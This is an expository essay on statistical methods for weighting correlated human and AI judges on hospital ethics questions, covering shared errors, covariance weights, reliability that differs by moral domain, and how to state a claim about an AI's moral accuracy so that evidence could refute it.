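Feng and colleagues choose the λ whose blend had the smallest errors on past forecasts. They tested this on US stock returns, using 13 economic and financial predictors. For forecasts one month ahead, λ was usually close to 1, and the blend beat the historical average even when equal weights and optimised weights each did worse than that average. For forecasts 12 and 24 months ahead, optimised weights performed best. Blending therefore suits a panel with a short track record. The administrator would need questions with accepted answers to choose λ. Her choice could decide the outcome in her three-judge panel, because if she starts from the covariance weights, the nurse loses the deciding vote at any λ above about 0.51.

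Splitting one vote among related experts requires less data, because it needs only a judgment about which experts are related. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds that if N experts are completely redundant, each should get 1/N of the weight that one would get alone, while independent experts keep their full weight. When experts form separate clusters, *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) recommends averaging within each cluster and then taking a weighted average of the results.

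When judges partly overlap, the formula for effective votes suggests giving each of k related judges 1/(1 + (k − 1)r) of its usual weight. Two AIs with a reliability of 70% and an error correlation (r) of 0.76 each get a weight of 0.48, for a total of 0.96, which matches the exact figure in the first table.

Covariance weights use the full pattern of shared errors and are best when someone can measure that pattern precisely, but they can be only slightly better than simpler methods. In an example from *Designing Independent Variation* (2026), a paper on price experiments, two sources have a correlation of 0.9 and a third is independent. Covariance weights give a variance 8.7% lower than a plain average. Giving the independent source half the weight and splitting the rest equally between the other two lowers it by 8.6%, without estimating a covariance.

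Large panels make the estimation harder because each pair of judges needs its own correlation estimate, and nine judges form 36 pairs. This may be why such weights helped on one of Kohli's tasks and hurt on another. When data are scarce, it may be better to estimate each judge's skill but only one correlation for the whole panel. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* reports that this approach beat the alternatives on economic and experimental forecasts.

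Ignoring dependence is dangerous even when every reliability estimate is correct. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of questions, but if their errors overlap as much as possible, both are wrong on 5%. Their shared verdict should get a weight of 5.14 in the first case and 2.89 in the second, which is slightly less than the better model's verdict should get alone. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes a case in which the independence formula, given correct accuracies, assigns a probability close to 1 to the wrong answer.

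Splitting one vote between the AIs is the most sensible starting point for the hospital. It protects against the most likely mistake, and the administrator can add estimated weights later if she gets enough questions with accepted answers.

### Why one weight per judge can mislead

A judge who correctly answers 90% of questions on promise-keeping and 60% of questions on end-of-life care will score 84% on a test in which four-fifths of the questions are about promises and the rest about end-of-life care. That score gives a weight of 1.66. The judge's weight on the hospital's end-of-life cases should be 0.41, so using the overall weight there would make the judge's verdicts count about four times as much as they should.

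AI judges do vary this much, at least on nonmoral tasks. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) scored 32 models on several language tasks. Grok 4.6 came last on one, agreeing with the human answers 59.7% of the time, and first on another, with 93.5%. The second task was easier for every model, but that can't explain the change in rank.

Using separate weights for each moral domain leaves fewer questions for each estimate. If the administrator divides 100 questions among five domains, the score of a judge with 60% reliability has a standard error of about 11 percentage points in each domain. AGORA reduces this problem by estimating how closely the qualities are related and using ratings of one to help estimate another. This slightly improved results on the two benchmarks with several qualities to rate.

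A judge may also need different weights for different verdicts. The imaginary judge who seldom condemned anything deserved nearly three times as much weight for a condemnation as for an approval. Shared errors can also favor one answer. Every model in Kohli's panel was wrong on 51 questions, and on about half of these the panel answered "contradiction", although only 16.5% of all the correct answers were contradictions. If AI advisers share a tendency to condemn too readily, the administrator should give their unanimous condemnations less weight than their unanimous approvals.

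### A claim that evidence could refute

Suppose a developer advertises that its AI is "more morally accurate than doctors". No result could refute this, because the developer can always say that the test used the wrong questions, doctors or answers. A testable version might be that the AI will match a panel's verdicts at least 5 percentage points more often than doctors do, on these terms:

| What the claim must name | Example |
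|---|---|
| Standard of correctness | The majority verdict of a named nine-person panel, after a day of discussion |
| Range of questions | 400 requests to withhold a diagnosis, drawn at random from all those made at 40 hospitals in 2027 |
| Human comparison group | Doctors on those hospitals' ethics committees, with a different doctor for each request |
| Conditions of judgment | The AI and the doctor read the same file, get no outside help and give one answer; the panel sees neither answer |
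| Assumed dependence | The requests are independent of one another; the panel may share errors with the AI or the doctors |
| Margin of error | About 5 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence |
| Refuting result | A 95% interval for the AI's lead that lies entirely below 5 points |

The margin assumes that on about a quarter of the requests, either the AI or the doctors match the panel, but not both. If they did equally well, the interval would run from the AI being 4.9 points behind to 4.9 points ahead, and the claim would narrowly fail. An observed AI lead of 5 points would be inconclusive, and confirming the claim would take a lead of about 10 points.

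The claim allows for shared errors because it is only about matching the panel. To make it a claim about moral truth, the developer would have to state how often the panel is wrong and which side shares its mistakes. A claim based on agreement rates also needs an explicit condition. For example, the administrator could say that each AI is more reliable than the nurse if the correlation between the AIs' errors is below 0.71 and the nurse's errors are independent of theirs.

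Extra AI judges don't make the margin much smaller. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that treating every vote as a separate observation made the results look more certain than they were. Similarly, a developer who runs ten versions of its AI on 400 requests still has a sample of 400 requests.

The random sample matters just as much. Suppose an AI screens 1,000 requests and sends 200 to the panel as probably wrong, and the panel condemns 120 of them. Then 60% of the AI's warnings were correct, but the panel hasn't seen the other 800 requests. The AI may have caught anywhere from 13% to all of the requests the panel would condemn. Chang and Zhang, who use the same numbers for AI systems that review scientific papers, calculate that checking a random 192 of the 800 would be enough to estimate the number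 missed to within 50, with 95% confidence. Without such a check, they recommend reporting a range.

### When the methods disagree

Suppose the AI contradicts itself on 2% of pairs in an invariance test but matches the expert panel on 60% of questions. These results are compatible, because a reversal rate of 2% is consistent with any reliability from 1% to 99%. On the 40% of questions where the AI and the panel disagree, exactly one of them is right. The AI is more reliable than the panel only if it is right on more than half of these, so the panel would have to be wrong on more than 20% of all questions.

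The administrator can then ask whether such a high error rate is plausible. It probably isn't for routine requests, but it would have been for a panel of American physicians asked in 1961 about telling cancer patients the truth. She should also read the disputed cases. If most of them involve patients who said they didn't want to know, the AI may be following a rigid rule. But if the AI takes account of patients' wishes and gives reasons the panel hadn't considered, the panel should reconsider those cases before she lowers the AI's weight.

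The opposite pattern, high expert agreement with low consistency, casts more doubt on the panel. Suppose the AI reverses itself on 30 of 100 pairs but matches the panel on 190 of the 200 answers. If the AI reverses itself on a pair and the panel doesn't, they must differ on at least one answer in that pair. Only 10 answers differ, so the panel must have reversed itself on at least 20 of the same 30 pairs. The AI has probably learned the panel's inconsistencies along with its judgments.

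Some disagreements come from different standards. If lay raters love the AI's advice but the experts reject its verdicts, averaging the two scores would produce a number with no clear meaning. The administrator should use the score for the standard she cares about and set the other aside.

When the methods concern the same standard and the same kind of question, she can use one to narrow the range of estimates that another allows. If the two AIs each reverse themselves on 30% of pairs, neither can be right more than 85% of the time. The agreement rates then imply that the nurse is right at least 73% of the time and that the correlation between the AIs' errors is at least 0.61. If each AI reversed itself on more than about 43% of pairs, its reliability would be below 78%, and the nurse would be more reliable than either AI.
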